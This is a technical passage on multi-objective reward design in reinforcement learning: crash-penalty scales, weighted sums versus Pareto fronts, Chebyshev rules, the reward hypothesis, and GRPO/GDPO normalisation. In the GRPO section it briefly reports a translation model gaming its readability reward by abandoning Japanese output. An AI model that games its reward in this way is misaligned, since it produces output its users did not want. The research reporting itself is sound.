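Isele and colleagues (2018) trained a car to cross an intersection with a reward of −0.01 for each 0.2-second step, −10 for a crash and +1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues assumed a path of 20 metres that takes 4 seconds. A successful crossing then returns 0.8, a crash halfway returns −10.1, and waiting until the 20-second limit returns −1. Crossing and waiting have the same expected return when the probability of success is 9.1 / 10.9, or about 0.83. That is roughly five successful crossings per crash, or one crash every 0.11 km. Under this reward,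 even a car that crashes on nearly one attempt in six gets a higher expected return from crossing than from waiting.

The strictest of the nine rewards, from Cai and colleagues (2019), favours driving as long as the car travels more than about 1 km per crash. For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated crash rates for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. They multiplied the crash rates for that age group by 37, an estimate of how much more often drivers crash when their blood alcohol is at or above 0.08%. The reward from Cai and colleagues would favour driving even by a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as these drunk teenagers.

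These figures are rough. Knox and colleagues had to assume speeds and trip lengths for several papers, and they left out discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training. The human figures count only crashes reported to the police. One of the nine rewards was for a racing game, which they say should not be judged by the standards of real roads. Still, such corrections would have to change the result by a factor of 2,000 before the figure for even the strictest reward matched the figure for drunk teenagers.

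The same reasoning can tell a designer how large the penalty should be. Suppose that a trip of 10 km is worth 100 points, that a parked car earns nothing, and that society tolerates one crash per million kilometres. Then

```
1,000,000 km per crash ÷ 10 km per trip = 100,000 trips per crash
100,000 trips × 100 points              = 10,000,000 points
```

so the crash penalty must be about ten million. With a smaller penalty, driving would pay even for a car that crashed more often than society tolerates. Put generally, the penalty is the reward per kilometre multiplied by the tolerated number of kilometres per crash. On the scale of Liang and colleagues, where a kilometre at 60 km/h earns 36,000, the same standard would require a penalty of 36 billion.

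### Can an agent learn under such a penalty?

A crash penalty of ten million points could keep a car that is still learning to drive parked, as a high spill penalty kept the drinks robot from moving. If the car crashes on one trip in ten, it loses about a million points per trip on average. Driving scores better than staying parked only when the car crashes less than about once in 100,000 trips.

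Knox and colleagues reply that this confuses the definition of the task with the method of teaching it. How bad a crash is doesn't depend on how well the car currently drives, so the true reward should stay fixed. To make learning possible, a designer can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or start with a low crash penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. The low penalties are temporary shaping, and the true reward still determines which policy is best at the end.

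The distinction seems right, but Knox and colleagues did not test the remedy and leave a demonstration to future work. The last stage would be the hardest, because a car that meets the standard crashes once in a million kilometres, so 100,000 km of training would usually contain no crash. The agent would almost never experience the penalty that is supposed to keep it at that standard.

*DriveMind* (2025), which presents a driving system built on vision-language models, reports results for agents trained on several earlier rewards. When the only reward was −1 for a collision, the car ended up at nearly zero speed. This only weakly supports the objection, because an agent that gets no reward for making progress does best to stand still however small the penalty is. A more relevant example is a reward that encouraged smooth forward driving and penalized collisions most heavily. It produced comfortable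 but often overly cautious driving, which the paper attributes to the large safety penalties.

Small crash penalties have still been used since the survey. The 2025 reward gives 25 for arriving and subtracts 10 for hitting another vehicle. If we count only these final rewards and give a parked car 0, driving scores higher on average than staying parked once more than two trips in seven succeed. One example can't show how common such rewards still are. A low penalty may be reasonable for training in a simulator, but it isn't a standard for how safe the finished car should be.

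### What happens when people search for weights

If the right weights depend on an unknown front, the direct approach is to train an agent for each of many settings and look at the results. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) measured how well this works as the number of requirements grows. Their agent had to reach a goal in a small video-game arena. It also had to look at a marker 90% of the time, stay out of lava 99% of the time and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time. Each requirement had its own penalty, applied on every step the agent broke it. They tried seven values for each penalty, using the grid described earlier.

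| Requirements | Training runs | Runs that met them and did the main task well |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | several |
| Marker, lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava, energy | 343 | 0 |

The marker requirement was easy to meet because an agent can look at the marker while walking to the goal. All seven penalties produced an agent that looked at it often enough, and many of these agents also did the main task well. The lava requirement interfered much more with the main task. Most agents given both requirements either broke one of them or did badly at reaching the goal.

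The experiment shows how quickly the number of training runs in a search can grow, but the failure of all 343 agents doesn't prove that no good weights exist. The result comes from one task. The search tried seven values for each weight, spread over a hundredfold range, so a narrow band of good weights could lie between two of them. Good weights could also lie outside that range, since one of the two good settings in the second search used the lowest value available. Each agent trained for 3 million steps. In a later experiment, which adjusted the weights during training and allowed 10 million steps, an agent met five requirements and still reached the goal. The three requirements were therefore compatible, and some of the 343 agents might have succeeded with more training. An engineer would also probably search more efficiently than by trying every combination.

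Weights were much easier to choose in a larger set of experiments. In *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025) trained over 500 policies for a simulated human arm with 26 muscles, each taking 12 to 72 hours. In one task the arm had to press whichever of four buttons matched a colour on a display. The reward combined a bonus for pressing the right button with penalties for distance from it and for muscular effort. With a bonus weight of 0.25 or less, the arm usually approached the button without pressing it. At every tested weight from 0.5 to 100, it succeeded on all trials under three of the four ways of measuring effort, though very large bonuses could slow learning.

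The difference probably comes from how much the goals conflict. Moving closer to the button and pressing it require almost the same movements, so changing their relative weights has little effect on the best policy. Effort does conflict with the task, and its weight mattered more. When Selder and colleagues made the effort penalty too large, the arm fell short of the buttons, and with one effort measure it did not move at all.

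A weight that works well may stop working when another part of the system changes. *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (2026) tests a method for steering an existing robot policy towards a requested route, and compares it with a weighted sum. The weighted sum matched the best results only when its weight was near 1. At much larger weights, the robot completed its task about as often as it did before any steering, but only because it had stopped following the request. The best weight also depended on the step size, a technical setting of the steering procedure, even though the preferences stayed the same. A weight of 1 was best at a step size of 8, but at a step size of 32 the result dropped to 55.6%. A weight of 0.1 still worked at the largest step size but did worse at the smallest. The paper's own method was less sensitive to its settings, though its average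 success rate was not significantly higher.

A goal's score can fall when its weight rises. Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, trained two language models to turn written descriptions into diagrams of business processes. The reward combined scores for correct syntax, readability and faithfulness to the description, with a penalty for invalid diagrams. When the three weights were equal, the Llama model scored 0.926 on syntax. When syntax had 60% of the weight and the other two goals had 20% each, Llama's score fell to 0.662. The Qwen model's syntax score barely changed, from 0.888 to 0.881. Across both models and all three goals, only Qwen's readability score clearly rose when that goal had more weight.

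This can't happen if training finds the best policy each time. Suppose policy A has the highest total under the old weights, and the designer then raises only the weight on syntax relative to the other goals. Policy B can overtake A only through the extra reward for syntax, so B's syntax score must be at least as high as A's. The penalty for invalid diagrams doesn't explain the result either, because Llama also produced fewer valid diagrams, 82 out of 105 instead of 102. The fall must have come from the training process.

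Some of the 0.264 drop may be due to chance. Rombach and colleagues coded the same equal-weight reward in two separate ways. When they trained Llama without first showing it example diagrams, the two versions scored 0.839 and 0.664 on syntax. Given a gap of 0.175 between mathematically identical rewards, it is hard to be confident that the weights caused the drop, especially with one run per setting. *GDPO* (2026) reports that when one goal is much easier than the others, language models often optimize mainly for that goal during training, whatever the weights are.

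## Trade-offs that no set of weights selects

The robot's middle policy, with 6 deliveries and 3 spills per shift, is Pareto-optimal, and an office manager might well prefer it to the other two. But no penalty per spill gives it the highest reward of the three, so even perfect training would not select it. Maximising a weighted sum with positive weights always produces a Pareto-optimal policy, but some Pareto-optimal policies can't be found this way, whatever the weights.

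The first half of that statement has a short proof. Suppose all weights are positive and some policy dominates the one with the highest weighted sum. The dominating policy is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one, so when each difference is multiplied by its weight, no term is negative and at least one is positive. The dominating policy therefore has a higher weighted sum, which is a contradiction. The proof needs positive weights because, if spills have a weight of zero, a policy with 10 deliveries and 9 spills ties with the fast policy, even though the fast policy dominates it.

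For the second half, let w again be the price of a spill in deliveries.

```
fast:     10 − 8w
middle:    6 − 3w
careful:   4

middle beats fast     if  6 − 3w > 10 − 8w,  so  w > 0.8
middle beats careful  if  6 − 3w > 4,        so  w < 0.67
```

No weight is both above 0.8 and below 0.67, so the middle policy never scores highest. It comes closest at a weight of 0.75, where it scores 3.75 and the other two policies tie at 4.

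A graph with spills on the horizontal axis and deliveries on the vertical axis shows why. Policies with the same total score lie on a straight line that rises by w deliveries per spill, and higher lines have higher scores. The best policy for a given w is the one on the highest line. The straight line from the careful policy to the fast one passes through 6.25 deliveries at 3 spills. The middle policy is a quarter of a delivery below it, so for any w, at least one of the other two policies scores higher. The policies that score highest for some w are on the *convex hull*, the outline that a rubber band would make around all the points. Hayes and colleagues conclude that a designer whose utility is a weighted sum with unknown positive weights needs to see only the policies on the hull, but one who knows only that more of each goal is better needs the whole Pareto front.

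*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) gives an even smaller example. A robot taxi starts in neighbourhood A with three time intervals left before it must recharge. It can serve three rides in A, two in B, or one in each, because driving across takes an interval. If a ride in A is worth a and a ride in B is worth b, the balanced plan beats three rides in A only if b is more than 2a, and beats two rides in B only if a is more than b. No positive values of a and b meet both conditions, so no choice of weights makes the taxi serve one ride in each neighbourhood.

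### Mixing two policies

A defender of weighted sums can answer that the list of three policies is too short. The robot could also draw lots at the start of each shift and use the fast policy in 3 shifts out of 8 and the careful one in the rest. Its averages would be

```
deliveries:  3/8 × 10 + 5/8 × 4 = 6.25
spills:      3/8 × 8  + 5/8 × 0 = 3
```

The mixture has the same average number of spills as the middle policy but makes 0.25 more deliveries on average. The middle policy is therefore not Pareto-optimal when the robot can randomise, so failing to select it is not a flaw in the weighted sum.

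The answer holds generally. An agent can reach any point on the straight line between two policies' average scores by choosing randomly between them, so the set of reachable averages is convex, meaning it has no dents. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) uses this fact for discounted tasks with finitely many states and actions. In these tasks the reachable averages form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces, and the Pareto front lies on its surface. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) covers tasks with long-run average costs, where each corner of the polytope belongs to a deterministic policy, one that never randomises. If the designer's utility function improves whenever one goal improves and the others stay the same, some best policy is a mixture of at most as many deterministic policies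 as there are goals. With deliveries and spills, two are enough. Every point on such a front also has the highest weighted sum for some choice of weights.

At a spill penalty of 0.75, the mixture has the highest weighted sum, 6.25 − 0.75 × 3 = 4, but so do the fast policy, the careful policy and every other mixture of them. Maximising this reward therefore doesn't favour a ratio of 3 shifts in 8 over any other. At any other penalty, one of the two policies scores higher than the mixture. To get the mixture, the designer has to set the probability separately or limit spills instead of penalising them.

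The mixture also has 8 spills in three shifts out of eight. Someone who works in the office during those shifts may not care that the average is 3.

### The utility of the average and the average of the utility

Whether the mixture is an improvement depends on when the designer applies the utility function u. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, set out the two possibilities. With r for the vector reward at step t,

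```
utility of the average:   u( E( Σ γᵗ r ) )
average of the utility:   E( u( Σ γᵗ r ) )
```

The first is usually called *scalarised expected return* and the second *expected scalarised return*. They are equal when the goals are combined with a weighted sum. Suppose instead that the manager values a shift at its number of deliveries if it has at most 3 spills, and at zero otherwise, and that each of the three original policies gives the same result every shift.

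| Policy | Utility of the average | Average of the utility |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 6 | 6 |
| Careful | 4 | 4 |
| Fast in 3 shifts of 8, otherwise careful | 6.25 | 2.5 |

The mixture ranks first in the left-hand column but below the careful policy in the right-hand column. No mixture can beat the best of its component policies in the right-hand column, because its average utility always lies between theirs. Randomising between policies therefore defends weighted sums only if the designer cares about average outcomes.

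The first criterion, the utility of the average, is sometimes the right one. If the office pays for cleaning by the month, good shifts make up for bad ones. But a patient who has one course of treatment gets no benefit from the average over other patients, so the second criterion, the average of the utility, fits better. Suppose the taxi serves only A on a third of its runs and only B on the rest. It averages 1 ride in A and 1.33 in B, which is a better average than the balanced plan gives, but on every run one neighbourhood gets no taxi. If the utility is the product of the two numbers of rides, the utility of the average is 1.33 and the average of the utility is 0. As Peng and colleagues point out, an algorithm that does well on the first criterion therefore guarantees nothing about the second.

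### Thresholds and strict priority

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes weighted sums as by far the most popular scalarisations for problems with several goals. The alternatives have lines of equal score that aren't straight, so they can select trade-offs where the Pareto front curves inward.

The manager's rule is a threshold. It selects the middle policy if the robot can't mix policies, but it treats 4 spills the same as 40. A robot that starts out spilling 10 drinks per shift earns nothing for getting down to 5. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) includes an example of another version, which sets a threshold for every goal and ranks policies by how many thresholds they meet.

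Under *strict priority*, or lexicographic ordering, the designer ranks the goals and compares policies on the first, using the second only to break ties. If avoiding spills comes first, the careful policy wins, and it would also beat a policy that made 12 deliveries per shift and spilled one drink in a thousand shifts.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) derives this ordering from an axiom called Safety First. The axiom concerns an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a plan worse than every safe plan. Two numbers then describe each plan: the probability of avoiding that outcome, and the expected reward if the agent avoids it. In the paper's example, certain states carry a 10% risk of disaster each time the agent leaves them. The agent gives up a high reward from one starting point because the route to it is riskier, but goes for the reward from another,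 where both directions are equally risky.

No penalty reproduces this ordering in every environment. With a crash penalty of ten million points, one extra point justifies a crash risk of up to one in ten million, and a larger penalty only makes the acceptable risk smaller. In a single known task with a limited number of policies, however, a large enough penalty does select the same policy as the ordering. For example, any penalty above 0.75 makes the robot careful. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that simpler rewards may be enough when the environment is known and fixed, and that goals nobody would ever trade off may be uncommon in practice.

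Strict priority is also difficult to apply in practice. An agent has to estimate its values from experience, and two estimates of a spill rate are almost never exactly equal, so the second goal may never affect the agent's choice. Some algorithms for strict priority therefore let the agent give up a small, fixed amount on the first goal, which means somebody must again choose a number.

### The Chebyshev rule

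The Chebyshev rule (also spelled Tchebycheff) measures how far a policy falls short of an *ideal point*, which combines the best value of each goal on its own. Usually no policy reaches it. The rule looks only at the largest weighted shortfall and prefers the policy for which this is smallest:

```
score = the largest of   wᵢ × (idealᵢ − Vᵢ)   over all goals i
```

For the robot, the ideal point is 10 deliveries and no spills. With both weights at 1, the fast policy's largest shortfall is 8, from its spills, and the careful policy's largest shortfall is 6, from its missing deliveries. The middle policy is 4 deliveries and 3 spills away from the ideal, so its largest shortfall is 4 and it ranks first. It stays first as long as neither weight is more than twice the other.

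Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026) state in *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* that the Chebyshev rule can select any Pareto-optimal solution, given suitable weights, whatever the shape of the front. The rule also breaks the tie between mixtures. If only averages count, the best mixture with equal weights uses the fast policy in 3 shifts out of 7, which makes both shortfalls about 3.4. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) compares the Chebyshev rule with weighted sums and with a third measure, a policy's distance from the Pareto front, and chooses the Chebyshev rule.

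Unlike a weighted sum with positive weights, minimizing the largest shortfall can select a dominated policy. A policy with 6 deliveries and 4 spills also has a largest shortfall of 4, so it ties with the middle policy, which dominates it. The tie occurs because only the worst goal counts, and breaking it requires another rule.

An early test used Deep Sea Treasure, a game in which a submarine searches a grid for ten treasures. The goals are to find a valuable treasure and to find it quickly, but the more valuable treasures are farther away. The front curves inwards along its whole length, so a weighted sum can favour only the nearest treasure or the farthest. In *Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé trained agents under many weights and measured the *hypervolume*, which for two goals is the area between the policies found and a fixed bad reference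 point. The hypervolume was 762 for weighted sums and 938 for the Chebyshev rule.

The weighted sums found only the nearest and farthest treasures, which can be checked by hand from the first figure. In the standard version of the game, the nearest treasure is worth 1 and lies one step away, and the farthest is worth 124 and lies 19 steps away. Measured from the reference point of 25 steps and no treasure, these two alone cover an area of 6 × 124 + 18 × 1 = 762.

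Modern algorithms train neural networks by small adjustments in whatever direction improves the score, and the Chebyshev rule suits them badly. Only the worst goal supplies a direction, and when a different goal becomes the worst, the direction jumps. A smooth version replaces the maximum with

```
score = μ × log( Σ exp( wᵢ × (idealᵢ − Vᵢ) / μ ) )
```

where μ is a positive number that sets the amount of smoothing. Every goal now has some influence, and the worst goal has the most. With both weights still at 1, the robot's policies score as follows (lower is better):

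| Policy | Largest shortfall | Smooth, μ = 1 | Smooth, μ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 8 | 8.00 | 11.71 |
| Middle | 4 | 4.31 | 10.44 |
| Careful | 6 | 6.00 | 10.37 |

With little smoothing, the middle policy wins easily. With μ at 10, the rule behaves much like a weighted sum and the careful policy wins, so too much smoothing again keeps the rule from selecting policies in the dent.

Murillo-González and colleagues add that no fixed μ is likely to suit a whole training run, because the sizes of the learning signals and the best values seen so far keep changing. Their method lowers μ as training progresses and raises it again when the goals pull the policy in opposing directions. They tested it on a ground robot that had to search an area quickly while staying out of sight, and on flying robots among moving obstacles. They report that it found policies in dents of the front that weighted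 sums could not reach, and that a fixed nonlinear rule was unstable there. *GraphAllocBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses the smooth rule. The benchmark simulates a city allocating resources to competing demands, and researchers can write the goal functions so that the front has dents.

These results don't show how often dents matter in ordinary tasks. In *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026) kept the weighted sum and changed only the stage of the learning update at which the weights are applied. On standard control benchmarks with up to nine goals, their single network covered a larger hypervolume than earlier methods, some of which train a separate network for each trade-off. They suggest that optimisation difficulties explain a significant part of the poor fronts in earlier work. This fits the geometry, because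 these benchmarks compare average returns, and the front for average returns has no dents when all randomised policies are available. Dents can remain if a network can't represent the right mixtures, or if the result of each episode matters and not just the average.

### Why the agent has to remember

Another drawback of a nonlinear utility is that the rewards already collected can change which action is best, so the agent can't always ignore them. With a weighted sum it can, because those rewards are the same for every action now available, and the agent only needs to maximise the rewards still to come.

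Peng and colleagues give an example in which an agent's totals on two goals are multiplied together. The agent can choose between a future that adds 1 to each goal and a future that adds 10 to the first goal only. If it has collected nothing so far, the totals are (1, 1) and (10, 0), with products of 1 and 0, so the first choice is better. If it has already collected 10 on the second goal, the totals are (1, 11) and (10, 10), with products of 11 and 100, so the second choice is better, although the state and the available actions are the same.

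The balanced taxi plan shows the same thing. The taxi is in neighbourhood A at the start and again after its first ride, but it should take a passenger the first time and drive to B the second time. A policy that depends only on the taxi's location can't do both reliably.

Adding the accumulated rewards R and the number of remaining steps t to the state solves the problem. Leaving out discounting, the value of the best policy is then

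```
V(s, R, 0) = u(R)
V(s, R, t) = the highest, over all actions, of the average of V(s′, R + r, t − 1)
```

where r is the vector reward for the action and s′ is the next state. The agent receives nothing along the way and the full utility at the end. To keep the number of states manageable, Peng and colleagues round the accumulated rewards down to a grid. They prove that the result is close to optimal when the utility changes smoothly. The manager's threshold doesn't, since one more spill can make a whole shift worthless.

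An agent that needs its accumulated rewards to choose its actions must keep receiving them after training. Vamplew and Foale argue that researchers had overlooked this. In their example, the first step gives either (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability, and the agent then chooses to add (4, 0) or (0, 4). The utility is the smaller of the two totals. If the agent knows what it received first, it can choose the other reward and get a utility of 4 every time. Otherwise, it chooses the same reward half the time, which gives a utility of 0, and so it averages 2.

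For a drinks robot, this could mean that a spill sensor fitted for training has to stay on in the office. A learned model of the rewards can replace the sensor, but in the example it would predict the average first reward, (2, 2), which doesn't help the agent choose its next action. If a third option always gave (3, 3), an agent without the sensor should take it, while an agent with the sensor should gamble. Vamplew and Foale therefore recommend using the reward model during training too if the true rewards won't be available later.

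In discounted tasks, the agent doesn't need this memory if only average returns matter. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* relies on an earlier theorem that policies that depend only on the current state can achieve any average returns that other policies can, though they may have to choose some actions at random.

### Whether one reward is enough

The dispute about single rewards that began with Sutton's reward hypothesis is largely about these cases. In *Reward is Enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. They treated reward as a single number, which they held can represent weighted combinations of goals, different trade-offs over time, and attitudes to risk. They also held that methods for special cases such as several goals usually don't generalise,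 while a solution to the general problem covers every special case.

*Scalar reward is not enough*, the reply led by Peter Vamplew, grants that maximising a single reward could produce some abilities, such as learning and imitation. It disputes the claim about combinations because weights miss the policies in dents in the Pareto front, and no single number can represent strict priority. It also reverses the claim about generality, arguing that methods for lists of rewards are more general because a single reward is a list with one entry. This last point is correct but doesn't settle much, because if every problem with several goals could be converted into one with a single reward, neither kind of method would be more general.

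The reply also appeals to biology. Evolution selects for reproduction, but animals have separate drives such as hunger, thirst and pain, which call for responses on different time scales. This is weaker evidence, because a single reward can depend on the animal's state, including how hungry it is, so having several signals doesn't show that one number couldn't produce the same behaviour. The reply's argument from flexibility seems stronger, because an agent that learns about each goal separately can adapt quickly when priorities change, while one that has seen only the total lacks the information to do so.

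Skalse and Abate prove a precise version of this claim for *Markov rewards*, which depend only on the current state and action. If such a reward ranks all policies the same way as a rule for combining several goals, then the rule must be equivalent to a weighted sum. In outline, this is because a policy's value under any Markov reward is a sum over state-action pairs, with each pair's reward multiplied by how often the policy visits that pair. Each goal's value is a sum of the same kind. If the designer's ranking depends only on the goals' values, then any change in these frequencies that leaves every goal's value unchanged must also leave the single reward's value unchanged, and only weighted sums of the goals have that property. So no Markov reward can reproduce strict priority, the worst-goal rule, counts of thresholds met or constraints, except in trivial cases such as a limit that every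 policy meets.

The requirement to rank *all* policies matters. If the reward only has to make one chosen policy the best, a Markov reward exists for any deterministic policy that depends only on the state. For the middle policy, the designer could give a reward of 1 whenever the robot does what that policy would do, but they would already need the policy that training was supposed to find. Skalse and Abate also argue for the stricter requirement because training in complex tasks rarely finds the best policy, so the reward has to rank the imperfect ones correctly too.

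Sometimes several policies are acceptable. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) shows that for some sets of acceptable policies, no Markov reward ranks every policy in the set above every policy outside it. It also gives efficient algorithms for checking whether a given set has such a reward. Suppose a robot should water a plant once a day, in the morning or in the afternoon, and its state records only the time of day. The rewards for the two good plans (water only in the morning, water only in the afternoon) add up to the same total as the rewards for the two bad plans (water both times, never water). If both good plans earn the maximum, both bad ones must too. Recording in the state whether the plant has been watered solves this. So does using several rewards, since *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that any set of deterministic policies can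 be characterised by a vector reward.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* asks what a person's preferences must be like for a single Markov reward to represent them. The preferences are over lotteries, which give each possible course of events some probability. There are five conditions:

- *Completeness*: the person can compare any two lotteries, or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: the preferences don't go round in circles.
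- *Independence*: a preference for A over B survives if the same chance of some third outcome replaces part of each.
- *Continuity*: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Temporal indifference*: whatever the agent has just experienced, the differences between possible futures keep their relative sizes, apart from discounting.

A reward exists exactly when all five hold, provided that the discount factor may vary from step to step. The rules for combining goals break different conditions:

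| What the designer wants | Condition it breaks | Can one reward rank the policies? |
|---|---|---|
| A weighted sum | None | Yes |
| The highest average of a nonlinear utility | Temporal indifference | Yes, if the state includes what the agent has accumulated |
| The highest nonlinear utility of the averages | Independence | In general, no |
| Strict priority | Continuity | No, though a large penalty may select the same best policy |

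The second row partly supports Silver and his co-authors on risk. Skalse and Abate prove that, with a discount factor of at least 0.5, no Markov reward can produce a return equal to any of the standard risk-averse utilities on every possible trajectory. If the state includes the accumulated reward, a reward that equals the change in utility at each step can do this. That reward is still a single number, but the agent has to keep track of every goal to compute it.

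The preferences in the third row break independence, which may or may not be a mistake. Suppose the manager wants as many deliveries as possible with an average of at most 3 spills. The manager then prefers the careful policy to the fast one, which breaks the limit, but also prefers a draw with a 3-in-8 chance of the fast policy, and the careful one otherwise, to the careful policy for certain. This pair of preferences violates independence. For a single shift, the pair seems mistaken, because if the draw came out as "fast", the manager would want to draw again. For an office with a monthly cleaning budget, preferring the draw makes sense, but the course of events that matters is then the whole month. If the month becomes the episode and the state includes the spills so far, the case belongs in the second row.

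This treatment doesn't work for strict priority, because the problem comes from the missing break-even lottery, not the length of the episode. A defender of the reward hypothesis can reply that nobody has such preferences, since people accept a small risk of death whenever they cross a road.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* also gives an efficient algorithm that builds the reward from the preferences, but designers usually lack the preferences it needs as input. For instance, the manager would have to say what chance of a shift with 8 spills is exactly as bad as losing two deliveries for certain.

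## How goals interfere during learning

The weights determine which policy is best, but training may not find it, as with the language model whose syntax score fell when syntax got more weight. A learning algorithm tries some actions, estimates from a small sample which did better than the policy's average, and makes those slightly more likely. The difference between an action's result and that average is called its *advantage*. When several goals contribute to the advantage, one can dominate because its scores vary most or because it is the easiest to improve, even if the designer cares more about another.

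### Conflicting gradients

A policy is usually a neural network with many adjustable numbers. A goal's *gradient* lists how fast its score rises as each of these numbers increases, and training changes the numbers by a small step in that direction. Suppose that the drinks robot's policy has only two numbers, and that the gradients are (4, 1) for deliveries and (−1, 1) for avoiding spills. To find how a step changes a goal, we multiply the matching entries of the step and the goal's gradient and add the results. Leaving out the size of the step,

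```
step                              deliveries   avoiding spills
(4, 1)    deliveries only            +17            −3
(−1, 1)   avoiding spills only        −3            +2
(3, 2)    the sum of both            +14            −1
```

Two gradients *conflict* when this product is negative, as it is here: 4 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = −3. A step along either gradient makes the other goal worse. With equal weights, training follows the sum of the gradients, which raises the total reward but makes the robot spill more, even though a step along (0, 1) would improve both goals. The combined step reduces spills only if their weight exceeds 1.5. This threshold depends on the gradients at this point in training, not on how bad a spill is.

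A single step like this does little harm, since the total has gone up. But after many such steps, the robot may rarely try the actions it would need to do well on both goals.

Ambadkar and colleagues found that the gradients of different goals opposed each other in 36% to 53% of training steps on simulated control tasks. Adding the goals' advantages together before the update removed 60% to 65% of their combined size. Some of this cancellation is intended in a weighted sum, because an action that gains 1 on one goal and loses 1 on an equally weighted goal has no net value. Their method applies the weights only after calculating each goal's update. With plain gradients, this would give the same result as applying them before, so any benefit must come from the nonlinear steps, which are rescaling each goal's advantages and *clipping* (limiting how far one update can change the probability of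 an action).

### When the noisiest reward wins

Much of the recent work on this problem concerns language models. A model that solves mathematics problems may get one reward for a correct answer, another for keeping the answer short and a third for using the required format. The usual algorithm is GRPO. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and GRPO adds up each answer's rewards and calculates

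```
advantage = (total reward − group mean) / group standard deviation
```

The standard deviation measures how far the totals typically lie from their mean. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

Rewards that vary more have more influence on this advantage. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) proved in *MO-GRPO* that for uncorrelated rewards and very large groups, the correlation between one reward and the advantage is that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total has a standard deviation of √(1² + 5²), or about 5.1. The correlations are then 0.20 and 0.98, so the steadier reward has little effect on the advantage.

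A reward with a larger spread should dominate if the spread reflects real differences in value, but not if it is just noise. In one test, an agent chose repeatedly among 50 options, each with its own average payoff. Three rewards gave this payoff with added noise, with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1, and one of the two less noisy rewards also subtracted a tenth of the noisiest. All three rewards were highest on average for the same option, so the goals did not conflict. GRPO still failed to learn the two less noisy rewards or learned them slowly, while a version that divided each reward by its own spread learned all three.

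They found a similar problem in translation from English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. The readability scores varied more than the accuracy scores. When they trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters using GRPO, readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 and accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese characters. One of its outputs was an English sentence that scored 0.99 for readability. Dividing each reward by its own spread gave a readability of 0.69 and an accuracy of 0.66. A separate language model preferred these translations to the untrained model's 69% of the time, compared with 36% for GRPO's. The readability score was still as easy to exploit, but it had less influence on training.

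### What GDPO changes

Summing the rewards first also makes different outcomes look alike. *GDPO*, which researchers at Nvidia published in January 2026, gives an example with two answers and two yes/no rewards. If one answer earns nothing and the other meets one goal, the totals are (0, 1). If the other answer meets both goals, they are (0, 2). After GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, both pairs become (−0.71, 0.71), so training reinforces meeting both goals no more than meeting one.

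Leaving out the division keeps the pairs apart, as (−0.5, 0.5) and (−1, 1). According to the paper, the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.2 is trained this way, to correct a bias related to the difficulty of questions. The researchers chose a different solution, group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation (GDPO), which has three steps:

1. For each question, take each reward separately, subtract its group mean and divide by its group spread.
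2. Multiply the results by the designer's weights and add them.
3. Subtract the mean of these sums over all the answers in the training batch and divide by their spread, so that updates don't grow as the designer adds rewards.

Before the third step, the two pairs become (−0.71, 0.71) and (−1.41, 1.41). The next example shows four answers to one question. (The two-answer figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of answers. The figures from here on divide by the number of answers.)

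| Answer | Correct | Short | Total | GRPO advantage | GDPO, after step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.73 | −1.58 |

GRPO gives A, B and C the same advantage. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove in *BalCapRLa* that this always happens when answers to the same question have equal totals, and they treat it as a loss of information. But a designer who deliberately chose equal weights has decided that a correct long answer and a wrong short one are equally good, and so has no reason to object. GDPO gives A more credit only because one answer in this group was correct and two were short. If one had been short and two correct, it would have favoured the short answer.

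With two equally weighted rewards, GDPO can't tell answers apart when all their totals are equal, although the paper suggests it can. Each answer is as far above the mean on one reward as it is below the mean on the other, and the spreads are equal, so the two parts cancel.

The researchers compared GDPO with GRPO on three tasks. In tool calling, a model must pick the right software function, fill in its inputs and follow an output format. In mathematics, one reward was for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. In coding, one reward was for passing tests, a second for staying within the length limit with code that passed every test, and a third for running without errors. The table gives percentages, and those for tool calling are averages over five runs. AIME is a mathematics competition, and CodeContests is one of four coding benchmarks.

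| Task and model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Accuracy | 17.9 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| | Correct format | 4.7 | 76.3 | 80.7 |
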